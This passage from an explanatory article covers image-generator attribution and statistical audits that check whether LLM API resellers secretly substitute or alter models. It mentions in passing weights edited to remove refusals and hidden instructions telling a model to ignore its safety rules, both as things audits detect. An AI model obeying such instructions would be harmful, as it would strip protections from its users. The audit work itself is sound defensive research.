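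| SpCon, with pictures from two outside sources | 95.8% | 45.7% | 39.5% |
| AEDR, an earlier method | 75.4% | 22.0% | 16.0% |

The average false-alarm rates stayed close to or below 1%, so editing mainly caused missed matches, which are the safer kind of error if the aim is to avoid false accusations. But 1% is about 400 times the overall rate in the Flickr camera test. Wang and colleagues had 2,800 non-matching pictures for each generator and type of edit, too few to confirm a rate as low as the Flickr one.

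The best results also required reference pictures from every competing source, which an investigator may not have. Even with those references, the area under the curve fell from 0.98 after one edit to 0.86 after two and 0.64 after three. Cropping a picture, adjusting its colours and posting it online may already amount to three edits.

### Generators that share a decoder

Developers usually train the VAE first and leave it unchanged while they train the denoiser. Others can then train a new denoiser, or adjust an existing one, and keep the VAE's decoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and several popular models that hobbyists built from them all use the same decoder.

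Meshram and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Diffusion Model Attribution via Spectral Coupling of Denoiser Responses*, generated 500 pictures with each of the two Stable Diffusion versions. Simple classifiers using the pixels or their frequencies did little better than chance at telling the versions apart. Two methods that test how well a candidate model's decoder can reproduce a picture did no better. Among five models with the same decoder, they named the right one 20% to 27% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

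This seems to conflict with Yao and Juarez's success with the six versions of StyleGAN2. The results probably differ because a GAN has no separate decoder that stays fixed, so further training can change the layers that produce the pixels. Those layers are identical in the two Stable Diffusion versions, so any difference between their images must come from the latent grid. Meshram and Chandrasekaran found almost no difference using simple classifiers, but a more powerful classifier might find one.

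An examiner who has the candidate models' weights can test their denoisers directly. Meshram and Chandrasekaran convert the questioned picture back into a latent grid, add noise of a chosen fineness and record how each denoiser responds. With eight candidates, they identified the right model 99.9% of the time. Accuracy was still between 89% and 96% after a single strong edit, though that test used only 20 pictures per model. *DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the VAE to find the model's family and the denoiser to choose a model within it. It correctly attributed 89.11% of pictures in a test with 24 models from six families.

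Outsiders can't use either method to test ChatGPT's or Firefly's denoiser, because the companies don't publish the weights. Both methods can also attribute an image to the wrong model in a family if the true one isn't among the candidates.

When several products share a decoder, a match to that decoder supports only the claim that one of them made the picture. If five products share it and nothing else distinguishes them, each is equally likely to be the source, even if the match is certain. The match also doesn't prove that a model generated the whole scene, because a real photograph passed through the encoder and decoder would pick up the same traces.

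Klier and Baier's very high scores leave a similar uncertainty. Their cropped test clearly separated ChatGPT from Firefly but included no other product that used either company's model. Pictures from another company's app that uses the same OpenAI model may well match the ChatGPT fingerprint. An examiner would have to generate pictures of the same size with that app and any other product suspected of using the model before attributing a picture to ChatGPT itself.

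## Comparing an API's answers with a reference model

A buyer who doubts an API endpoint can choose the prompts and repeat them as often as the budget allows, whereas an examiner with a questioned picture can use only the traces it contains. The buyer sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to the genuine model, which can be reached through the official API or run as a local copy. The buyer then computes a distance between the two sets of answers and flags the endpoint if the distance is too large.

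Two sets of answers differ even when the same model wrote both, because the software draws each token at random. The buyer therefore needs to know how large a distance chance alone would produce and to decide in advance which other differences to tolerate.

### What counts as the same model

No single test suits every buyer, because one may insist on the exact weights, another may accept a quantized copy, and a third may only want to know whether the endpoint serves some descendant of the model.

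Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese designed *LLMmap* (2024) to identify the model behind an application whose instructions and settings outsiders can't see. They looked for questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers similarly under all settings. Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct gave DeepMind as its maker. Questions about training data work better, because even made-up answers tend to differ between models. LLMmap sends eight questions, converts the answers into a list of numbers and picks the candidate model whose list is closest. It distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy.

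Because LLMmap ignores settings, it can also miss changes that matter to a buyer. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) tested it on models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, and it generally reported the original model. It is also unreliable at tracing derived models to their parents. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it ranked the true parent first in only 5 of 22 cases.

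FLIPS is meant to detect such changes. It prompts the model for a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the reply into zeros and ones. It then computes 57 statistics, including how often the sequence switches and how long its longest runs are, and a classifier compares them with those of known configurations. The sequences are far from random. For most word pairs, the model was much more likely to produce one word than the other at more than three-quarters of the steps, so the weights and settings determined much of the sequence.

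Richardeau and colleagues built 237 configurations from 25 public models by varying the temperature, hidden instructions, quantization and refusals. With 32 queries, FLIPS identified the right configuration 76.6% of the time, while LLMmap, retrained for the same task, reached at most 33.4%. FLIPS did much worse at recognizing configurations missing from its list. It flagged 41.1% of them as unknown, and more than three-quarters of its "unknown" flags were wrong.

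The first version of FLIPS reported 96.2% accuracy with eight queries, but an error in the code had leaked the correct answers. Some statistics are undefined for some sequences, and the code filled each gap with the average for that sequence's configuration, which revealed the configuration. Without the leak, the original method scored 24.6%. The redesigned method scores 60.1% with eight queries. Other researchers found the error, which is a good reason to test an audit tool independently before relying on its published error rates.

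### Maximum mean discrepancy

A buyer who wants the same distribution of answers, not just the same model name, can use a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a measure of similarity between two answers, $k(y, y')$. Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which both answers have the same token. For one prompt, the statistic is

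$$\mathrm{MMD} = \overline{k}_{\text{ref,ref}} + \overline{k}_{\text{API,API}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{ref,API}}$$

where each bar denotes an average over pairs of different answers. If the same model wrote both sets, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, and the result should be close to zero.

Suppose the reference model answers "the river rose" and "the river fell", and the API answers "a river rose" and "a storm broke". The two reference answers have the same word at two positions, and the two API answers at one. Comparing each reference answer with each API answer gives 2, 0, 1 and 0 matches, an average of 0.75. The MMD is $2 + 1 - 2 \times 0.75 = 1.5$.

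To judge whether 1.5 is large, the buyer can pool the four answers, divide them into two new pairs and compute the MMD again. The other two possible divisions give 0 and −1.5. The original division gives the highest value of the three, but that would happen by chance a third of the time. With hundreds of answers there are too many divisions to try them all, so the buyer tries a random selection, perhaps 1,000. The p-value is the share of these that give an MMD at least as high as the original, and the buyer flags the endpoint if the p-value is below the chosen false-alarm rate.

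Gao and colleagues tested this comparison with 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a Wikipedia passage. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median detection rate was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and watermarking. The test compared tokens, but many APIs return only text. Comparing characters instead lowered the detection rate.

They then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version. Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. If all 31 had been faithful, the chosen false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced about 0.3 failures, so chance does not plausibly explain eleven. *API-TAIL* extends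 this method to allow for many legitimate configurations rather than just two.

But the failures don't show that the providers had substituted other models. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and its answers were also less varied. A provider running the right weights could produce the same effect by using a lower temperature than requested.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an API serves the reference model either. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, disclosed that it used quantization but passed every test. The endpoints that Gao and colleagues tested may not have been quantized, or the test may have missed the quantization. Cai and colleagues found that the same kind of test detected quantized copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. For two 70-billion-parameter models, the detection rate fell to about the false-alarm rate when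 only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized copy.

MMD also depends heavily on the similarity measure. Counting matches by position makes it sensitive to anything that shifts the text. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that MMD flagged one Mistral endpoint in every trial because the API dropped the space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, MMD flagged the endpoint in 21.1% of trials. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to the tools a model chooses instead of to its text.

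### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Zhu and colleagues' own test needs only one API answer per prompt, but the buyer must have the genuine model's weights. For each prompt, the buyer generates 100 reference answers and scores every answer, including the API's, by how predictable its tokens are. At each step, the genuine model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear. A token ranked first adds zero, while one ranked twentieth adds about 3.0 before averaging.

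The buyer then finds where the API's answer falls among the 100 reference scores:

$$r = \frac{(\text{reference scores below it}) + U \times (\text{reference scores equal to it})}{100}$$

Here $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API's answer scores higher than 80 reference answers and ties with four, $r$ is between 0.80 and 0.84. When the endpoint serves the genuine model with the same settings, its answer comes from the same distribution as the reference answers, so every rank is equally likely and $r$ should spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. A weaker model may produce tokens to which the genuine model assigns low probability, which pushes $r$ towards 1, while a lower temperature pushes it towards 0.

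The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the values are:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts and $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest value. With four prompts, perfectly even values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Values of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give a statistic of 0.02. Values of 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 give 0.36, which looks suspicious but is not significant at the 5% level with so few prompts.

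Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with MMD, giving each test 100 API answers. They varied the share of requests sent to a quantized copy from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. For an honest endpoint, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05.

| Quantized substitute | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
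| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Both tests mostly missed the 8-bit copies. The rank test was much better at detecting hidden instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules, with scores between 0.858 and 0.895.

The rank test is harder for a provider to recognize as an audit than MMD is. MMD needs repeated answers to the same prompts, which look unusual, while the rank test works with ordinary questions that each appear once. Zhu and colleagues have not tested it against a provider that knows exactly how it works. A buyer also cannot use it for GPT-5 or any other model whose weights are secret.

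### One-word answers

Audits can be much cheaper if they use very short answers. Language models asked for a random number between 1 and 100 give some numbers far more often than others, and which numbers those are differs between models. In one set of 30 answers per model, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47.

The buyer can compare two sets of such answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ be the shares of reference and API answers that are $x$, and let $M(x)$ be the average of the two. The divergence is

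$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no answer in common. Suppose the buyer asks each source for a random number 20 times and gets these invented results:

| Answer | Reference | API | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 37 | 6 | 6 | 0.3 |
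| 73 | 2 | 10 | 0.3 |

The first sum is $0.6\log_2(0.6/0.4) + 0.3\log_2(0.3/0.3) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.3)$, or about 0.192. The second is about 0.168, so the divergence, which is their average, is 0.18. Two sets of 20 answers from the same source would have a divergence of roughly 0.04 on average, and a divergence of 0.18 or more would occur about 1% of the time.

A researcher tried this in July 2026 on 165 models sold through OpenRouter, a large reseller, and collected about 326,000 answers to 40 prompts, which asked for things such as a random number, colour or city in four languages. For a single prompt, the median divergence was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models. The invented endpoint's divergence from its reference, given above, would therefore be higher than is usual for the same model but much lower than is usual for a different one.

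Averaging over all 40 prompts gave an equal error rate of 7.3%, measured at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts different ones. With eight prompts, each sent 15 times for a total of 120 queries, the rate was 10.6%. The eight-prompt audit costs very little, but at that rate about 17 of the 165 genuine models would fail.

Even these rates are probably optimistic for a real audit, because the genuine comparisons split answers from the same mix of providers into two halves. When the reference came from a different provider, the area under the curve fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The study also left out models that always reason before they answer, because the reasoning may change the final word.

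Short random answers can also help to estimate how many requests a provider diverts to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* counts "tells", replies that the genuine model rarely gives. If the genuine model produces tells at a rate $a$, the substitute at a rate $q$ and the endpoint at a rate $f$, the estimated share of diverted requests is

$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{f-a}{q-a}$$

For example, if the rates are 5% for the genuine model, 65% for the substitute and 23% for the endpoint, the estimate is $18/60$, or 30%. In tests on commercial models, the method detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models whose tells differed clearly enough. If the buyer has no samples from the substitute, the method gives only a lower limit.

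### The audit of unofficial resellers

In an audit published in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues used both LLMmap and MMD to check three unofficial resellers. They tested eight models at each, 24 endpoints in all. LLMmap matched 11 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their distance from its database entry was more than 1.25 times that of the official API.

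Some of the 11 mismatches are better evidence of cheating than others. Two endpoints sold as the reasoning model DeepSeek-Reasoner matched the non-reasoning DeepSeek-Chat, and one sold as GPT-4o-mini matched the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Both substitutions could save a provider money. But another endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. A provider has little reason to make those substitutions, so LLMmap may have failed to distinguish related models.

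The match between GPT-5 endpoints and GLM-4-9B is doubtful for another reason. The two endpoints scored only 2.22 and 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. GLM-4-9B, with nine billion parameters, should have done far worse. Perhaps the resellers served different models at different times, or served GPT-5 with altered settings that led LLMmap to misidentify it. However, MMD detected differences between both endpoints' answers and the official ones on AIME and on a set of advanced science questions.

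MMD flagged 40 of the 66 comparisons across all endpoints and question sets. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would have flagged about three if every endpoint had matched the official API. The two methods sometimes disagreed. LLMmap identified Gemini-2.5-flash correctly at all three resellers, and MMD found no difference on the mathematics problems. But it flagged all three on two sets of harmful requests, and the model's accuracy on medical questions had fallen sharply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money.

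Running the suspected substitute on the same questions can help check a match. Zhang and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 42.93% on the science questions, close to the official GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%, but 3.33% on AIME, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%. A buyer who tested only the science questions could easily have missed that substitution.

The test on endpoints whose true model was known supports the audit less than its low error rates suggest. Zhang and colleagues served GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-flash as Gemini-2.0-flash, and DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-Reasoner, choosing these substitutions because the audit had pointed to them. LLMmap had few misses, so it can recognize these three substitutes, but the test did not measure how often it would name the wrong model if the real substitute were missing from its database.

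### Millions of pixels and hundreds of answers

In the earlier camera example, the fingerprint accounted for only a ten-thousandth of the variation in the noise, yet with a million pixels the match was ten standard deviations above chance. An API audit may have 250 answers. If a change to the model raises the probability of a particular answer from 50% to 51%, the expected shift over 250 answers is only about 0.3 standard deviations. A shift of ten standard deviations would require 250,000 answers, even if the buyer knew the genuine model's probability exactly.

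This is why the tests in this section recognize an unrelated model much more easily than a lightly quantized copy. If one model always chooses 42 and another usually chooses 53, a few answers are enough to tell them apart. Each token in an answer depends on those before it, so a thousand tokens from one answer are not a thousand independent measurements. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* therefore uses many separate queries instead of one long reply.

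Buyers can partly make up for the small sample by choosing sensitive prompts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost tied, then use a low temperature. Suppose the two probabilities are 51% and 49%. At a temperature of 0.1, the formula given earlier turns these into about 60% and 40%. If an update to the model reverses the original probabilities, the low-temperature ones reverse too, so a shift of two percentage points becomes one of 20. Chauvin and colleagues report that their method costs a thirtieth as much as existing ones. It is designed to detect when an endpoint changes, so a buyer can't use it to check whether the endpoint served the right model to begin with.

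A buyer can also keep sending queries, whereas a camera examiner can't get more pixels from a questioned photograph. But extra queries can cause a test to flag honest providers. Two honest providers of the same model rarely produce exactly the same probabilities, because their chips, software or numerical precision differ, so a test for exact equality will flag almost any of them with enough queries. Camera comparisons don't have this problem, because the noise of two cameras that share no pattern remains unrelated however many pixels the examiner compares. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model and flagged 14.

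## Keeping honest APIs from being flagged

A test that compares an endpoint with one reference checks whether the provider runs the model exactly as the auditor does. The buyer usually cares about the broader hypothesis that the provider runs the right model in some acceptable way. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis because it covers many legitimate configurations. Auditors who test the narrow hypothesis but report the result as an answer to the broad one will accuse honest providers.

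### How honest providers differ

Providers choose other settings besides temperature. Many truncate the list of possible tokens by discarding the least likely ones before each draw. Some apply penalties that lower the probability of tokens already in the reply. Others add hidden instructions, known as a system prompt. Providers also differ in their chips, software and numerical precision.

The software alone can change a model's results substantially. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five inference engines, the programs that load a model's weights and generate text, with a standard reference program. The tests used the same weights, chip and prompts, and always took the most probable token. In the most extreme case, a small reasoning model scored 78.5% on a set of school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.9% with an engine called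 Ollama. For three of the five models tested, scores on those problems varied by less than half a point across all the programs. Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to some engines' default settings and partly to rounding. If rounding changes one token, the rest of the answer can change too.

Hidden instructions cause false alarms even when nothing else changes. *AgentProv* describes an experiment that gave five small models three different system prompts: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, Gao and colleagues' MMD test flagged 10 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt, and Zhu and colleagues' rank test flagged 8. The MMD test flagged three of the five models when the prompt was just a single space. These results are consistent with the tests' mathematics. Zhu and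 colleagues' 5% rate, for example, holds only when the endpoint and the reference use the same settings.

Such additions are common. Providers report how many input tokens each request contained, and an auditor can compare that number with a local count. This check showed that 44% of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter departed from the model's official message format.

The simplest remedy is the rule that Gao and colleagues used, which flags an endpoint only if it differs from both of two accepted versions of the weights. If an honest provider runs the 16-bit version, the comparison with that version gives a false alarm no more often than the chosen rate. The endpoint is flagged only if it also fails the other comparison, so the overall false-alarm rate can't be higher. The same argument works for any number of legitimate configurations. However, the rule detects fewer substitutes, because a substitute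 that resembles any one of those configurations isn't flagged.

Auditors can also look for questions whose answers hardly depend on the settings. *AgentProv* records which of several equivalent tools, such as calendar programs, a model uses, and it flagged only one of the 15 combinations. KBF, the method from Fang and colleagues, uses questions about obscure numerical facts near the limit of a model's knowledge. In a test of four models, each repeated its own earlier answers, right or wrong, 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

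KBF also measures how often the genuine model gives inconsistent answers. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its answer to 4.3% of 681 questions. The method takes an upper confidence limit for this rate, a little over 6%, and flags an endpoint only if its answers disagree with the stored ones significantly more often than that.

Fang and colleagues tested honest endpoints for five models, each with six combinations of role instructions, temperature and added documents. KBF flagged none of the 30 setups, while the MMD test flagged 29 and LLMmap flagged 19. Even if the 30 trials were independent, KBF's false-alarm rate could still be up to about 10% by the rule of three.

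### Scoring a reply at the right temperature

*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026 by TokenRhythm Technologies, tests the composite null directly. It aims to detect providers that divert a small share of requests to a cheaper model. Changing the temperature or system prompt affects every reply, whereas diverting one request in ten affects only a tenth of them. The test therefore tries to remove what the whole batch has in common and then counts the replies that still look odd.

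The auditor must have the genuine model's weights. For each reply, the auditor runs the text through the model and records the probability of every token at some temperature $T$. The surprisal of a token, $s_t(T)$, is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The model's probabilities also determine the average surprisal to expect at that position, $H_t(T)$, and its variance, $\sigma_t^2(T)$. The score for a reply of $L$ tokens is

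$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left[s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

The score is the reply's excess surprisal divided by the typical size of that excess when the genuine model writes the reply at temperature $T$. Genuine replies should therefore score near zero, and few should exceed 3.

Suppose the genuine model has two possible tokens at every position in a 30-token reply, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. It should produce the less likely token about six times. A reply with exactly six of these has a $z$ of 0, while 12 give a $z$ of 2.7 and 13 give 3.2.

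This calculation fails if the auditor assumes the wrong temperature. As in the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 turns the two probabilities into 0.94 and 0.06. If the auditor requests 0.5 but the provider uses 1, an honest reply contains about six unlikely tokens, while the auditor expects fewer than two. About 57% of honest replies would score above 3. If the auditor scores the same replies at a temperature of 1, only about 0.3% do.

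The auditor doesn't know which temperature the provider used, so the test estimates it from the replies. It tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and chooses the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero:

$$\hat T = \arg\min_T \left|\sum_{r=1}^{N} z_r(T)\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of replies. The fitted temperature need not match the provider's actual setting. If a repetition penalty makes all the replies more surprising, a higher fitted temperature can also account for much of that effect.

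The substitute's replies also affect the fit. In one set of simulated audits, diverting 10% of requests to the substitute raised the average fitted temperature from 0.498 to 0.567, which slightly weakens the evidence of substitution.

Maximum likelihood, the more common way to fit a temperature, gives more weight to replies with more variable surprisal. It produces almost the same temperatures but leaves more high scores among honest replies from unusual configurations, so the threshold has to be higher. Using maximum likelihood reduced detection of the main substitute by 9 to 63 percentage points on three of the four sets of replies, while detection stayed at 100% on the fourth.

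### A threshold for many configurations

After the fit, the auditor counts the replies with scores above 3. Call this count $K$. To decide how many are too many, the auditor generates honest replies under each configuration $c$ in a pool of legitimate ones. For each configuration, 2,000 simulated audits show how $K$ varies, and the auditor finds its 95th percentile. The threshold is the largest of these percentiles:

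$$\tau = \max_{c}\; q_{0.95}(K \mid c)$$

An endpoint fails only if $K$ exceeds $\tau$, meaning it exceeds the limit for every configuration in the pool. Gao and colleagues applied this rule to two versions of the weights. Here it is extended to between 16 and 19 configurations, which include different temperatures and truncation settings, a default system prompt, several penalties, and weights stored with 8 or 4 bits. A buyer who regards a 4-bit copy as a substitute would have to remove it from the pool.

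Whether an honest provider passes can depend on which configurations are in the pool. The developer of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models in the study, applies a penalty at its own endpoint. The test flagged that endpoint in 26.9% of audits of short replies when the researchers left penalties out of the pool, and in 3.5% when they included them.

For an audit of 200 replies, the thresholds were between 5 and 8. If a provider diverts 10% of requests to a substitute model, about 20 of the replies come from the substitute, and fewer than half of those need to stand out for the audit to flag the API.

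### What the pooled test catches

The researchers sent requests to 26 endpoints that appeared to serve Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B honestly. They created the substitution cases by mixing replies from other models with genuine ones. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and were requested at a temperature of 0.5, while long replies had up to 400 tokens and used the provider's default settings.

| Claimed model and replies | Main substitute | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint | 10% substitution detected, 200 requests | 10% substitution detected, 400 requests |
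|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B | 3.5% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.2% | 69% | 93% |
| Gemma-4-31B, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.3% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |

The low figure of 33% comes from a hard case, because the main Qwen substitute is the previous release of the same model. At the same rate of substitution, the test detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model, almost every time. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and required two to eight minutes of computation on one GPU.

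The test detected the substitute Qwen3.6-27B in at most 7% of cases when the model came from its developer's own platform and wrote long replies, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them diverted. The table shows the same model from another provider, which the test detected in 69% of cases. Sending more requests doesn't help if the substitute's replies hardly ever score above 3. The platform's default settings may keep unlikely tokens out of its replies, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

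The false-alarm results look good for the 26 endpoints, but the researchers had set aside ten others that used 4-bit floating-point weights, documented their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. The Qwen endpoint with a documented system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Five of the six Gemma endpoints in this group had false-alarm rates between 13% and 53% on long replies. If a buyer accepts those practices as legitimate, the pool is too narrow.

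The small number of endpoints also limits the conclusion. None of the 26 exceeded the study's maximum false-alarm rate of 10%. If they were a random sample, we could be 95% confident only that no more than about 11% of similar endpoints exceed that rate. The researchers simulated 4,000 audits for each endpoint, but those audits reuse the same provider's replies, so they don't show how often other providers would be flagged.

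The researchers also recalibrated the MMD and rank tests with the same pool and tried them on short replies. Neither test detected any of the main 10% substitutions with 200 requests, probably because their scores change with the temperature. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging honest APIs at any legitimate temperature also misses APIs that substitute a small share of replies. *API-TAIL* has the same weakness without its temperature fit. With the temperature fixed at 1, it detected nothing on three of the four sets of replies.

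The same team designed the new test and adapted the older ones, so an independent comparison would be useful. The team also ran a separate check with ten answers per prompt, which is closer to the original MMD procedure, and again detected nothing. These zero detection rates are compatible with the 77.4% median that Gao and colleagues reported, because Gao's simulations used a single known reference and changed every answer rather than one in ten.

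### Long conversations change the answers

A pool of settings can still leave out the conversation. Chat APIs generally don't remember earlier messages, so the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each new message. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied a reseller that forwards the first four turns to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. In an eight-turn conversation, the last four turns contain 79% of the input tokens, so this would cut the reseller's bill by 52% to 61%.

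The substitute then continues a conversation that the genuine model began and picks up that model's style. A text classifier recognized that Claude Haiku 5.5 was not Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87% of Haiku's own conversations, but in only 54% of the conversations Haiku took over from Sonnet.

The genuine model's answers can also change during a long conversation. Tian asked nine models for random numbers and coin flips in fresh conversations and set a threshold that flagged about 5% of honest sessions. He then asked each model the same questions partway through a long conversation that the model had written itself. The threshold flagged Gemma-3-27B in 100% of these honest sessions and Sonnet in 28%. When asked for a random digit, Gemma answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. The MMD test, using fresh conversations as the reference, flagged all nine honest models in 55%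 to 100% of trials.

These results seem to contradict *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), the study of one-word answers from 165 models. Averaged over its 40 prompts, the median Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.227 between providers of the same model and 0.463 between different models. By that measure, a model's answer patterns stay largely the same when the provider changes.

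But Bruckner asked every question at the start of a new conversation. Gemma can answer 3 very consistently there and still switch to 7 after a long exchange, so stored answers from new conversations are a reasonable reference for other new conversations but a poor one for long ones. Even in new conversations, answers were not fully stable across providers. Of the 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, 10 were farther apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs.

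KBF's factual questions worked better. With its own calibration, Tian's smaller version of the method flagged only 3% of honest long sessions and still caught 97% of substitutes. However, the method needs enough facts that a model repeats reliably. Tian found 118 each for Gemma and Qwen3 but only six for OLMo, too few to run the test.

### Ranking a reply among the genuine model's own

In LINEUP, Tian's main remedy, the auditor sends the official API the same conversation that the reseller received, including the full history and the latest message. The auditor does this several times, usually four, then scores how closely each answer resembles the claimed model's writing. A text classifier can produce this score, so the auditor doesn't need the model's weights.

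As in Zhu and colleagues' rank test, the auditor then finds where the reseller's reply falls among the $m$ reference answers:

$$u = \frac{(\text{references that score lower}) + V \times (\text{references that score the same} + 1)}{m+1}$$

$V$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the four references score 2.9, 3.4, 1.8 and 2.2, and the reseller's reply scores 1.1. No reference scores 1.1 or lower, so $u = V/5$, which is between 0 and 0.2. If the reply had scored 2.0, one reference (1.8) would have been lower, and $u$ would have been between 0.2 and 0.4.

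If the reseller is honest, the genuine model wrote all five answers from the same history with the same settings. The answers are then exchangeable, so the reseller's reply has a one-in-five chance of taking each rank, from highest score to lowest. The random number spreads $u$ evenly within each fifth, so $u$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An honest reply therefore has exactly a 5% chance of a $u$ below 0.05.

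This argument holds even if the classifier scores replies poorly. Poor scoring makes a substitute model harder to catch, but it can't make an honest reply more likely to rank last. The auditor also doesn't need to know how the model's answers drift in a long conversation, because the references drift in the same way.

One turn provides little evidence, however. Even if a substitute's reply always comes last among the five, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 and falls below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. The auditor therefore combines several turns with a formula from the statistician Ronald Fisher:

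$$X = -2\sum_{t=1}^{k}\ln u_t$$

Low values of $u$ make $X$ large. For an honest reseller, $X$ follows the chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom, so after four turns it exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time. If the four values of $u$ are 0.10, 0.06, 0.30 and 0.12, $X$ is 16.9 and the session fails, although no single value is below 0.05. An honest session would produce an $X$ that high about 3% of the time.

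The references for each turn must follow the actual conversation, including the reseller's earlier replies. Otherwise, an odd reply in one turn could make the next one look suspicious even if the genuine model wrote it.

Tian tested the method on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with three substitutes for each. After four turns, it flagged 9 of 160 honest sessions (5.6%) and detected 81% of the 240 sessions with a substitute. The detection rate ranged from 57% when MiniMax M3 replaced Sol to 97% when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GPT-6 Luna replaced it. If a substitute's reply ranked last every time, the formula would flag about 96% of sessions after four turns, so the best results are close to the maximum possible with four references per turn.

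A fixed threshold on the same classifier's scores did almost as well, with 77% detection and 9% false alarms. But setting that threshold required honest sessions from the same period with the same settings, which an auditor will rarely have. With a weaker classifier, the ranking method detected 75% of substitute sessions, compared with 55% for the fixed threshold.

Occasional substitution is much harder to detect this way. In tests on local models with eight references per turn, replacing a quarter of the later replies was detected in only about 35% of sessions after eight turns. *API-TAIL* can detect lower rates of substitution because it examines hundreds of replies and needs only a few very odd ones.

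### Stored calibration and fresh references

A pool of configurations can go out of date without any provider cheating. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, repeatedly sampled providers' answers to fixed prompts and looked for changes. In November 2025, nearly every check of Kimi-K2 at the provider DeepInfra showed a new change, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed none. The following month they detected a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

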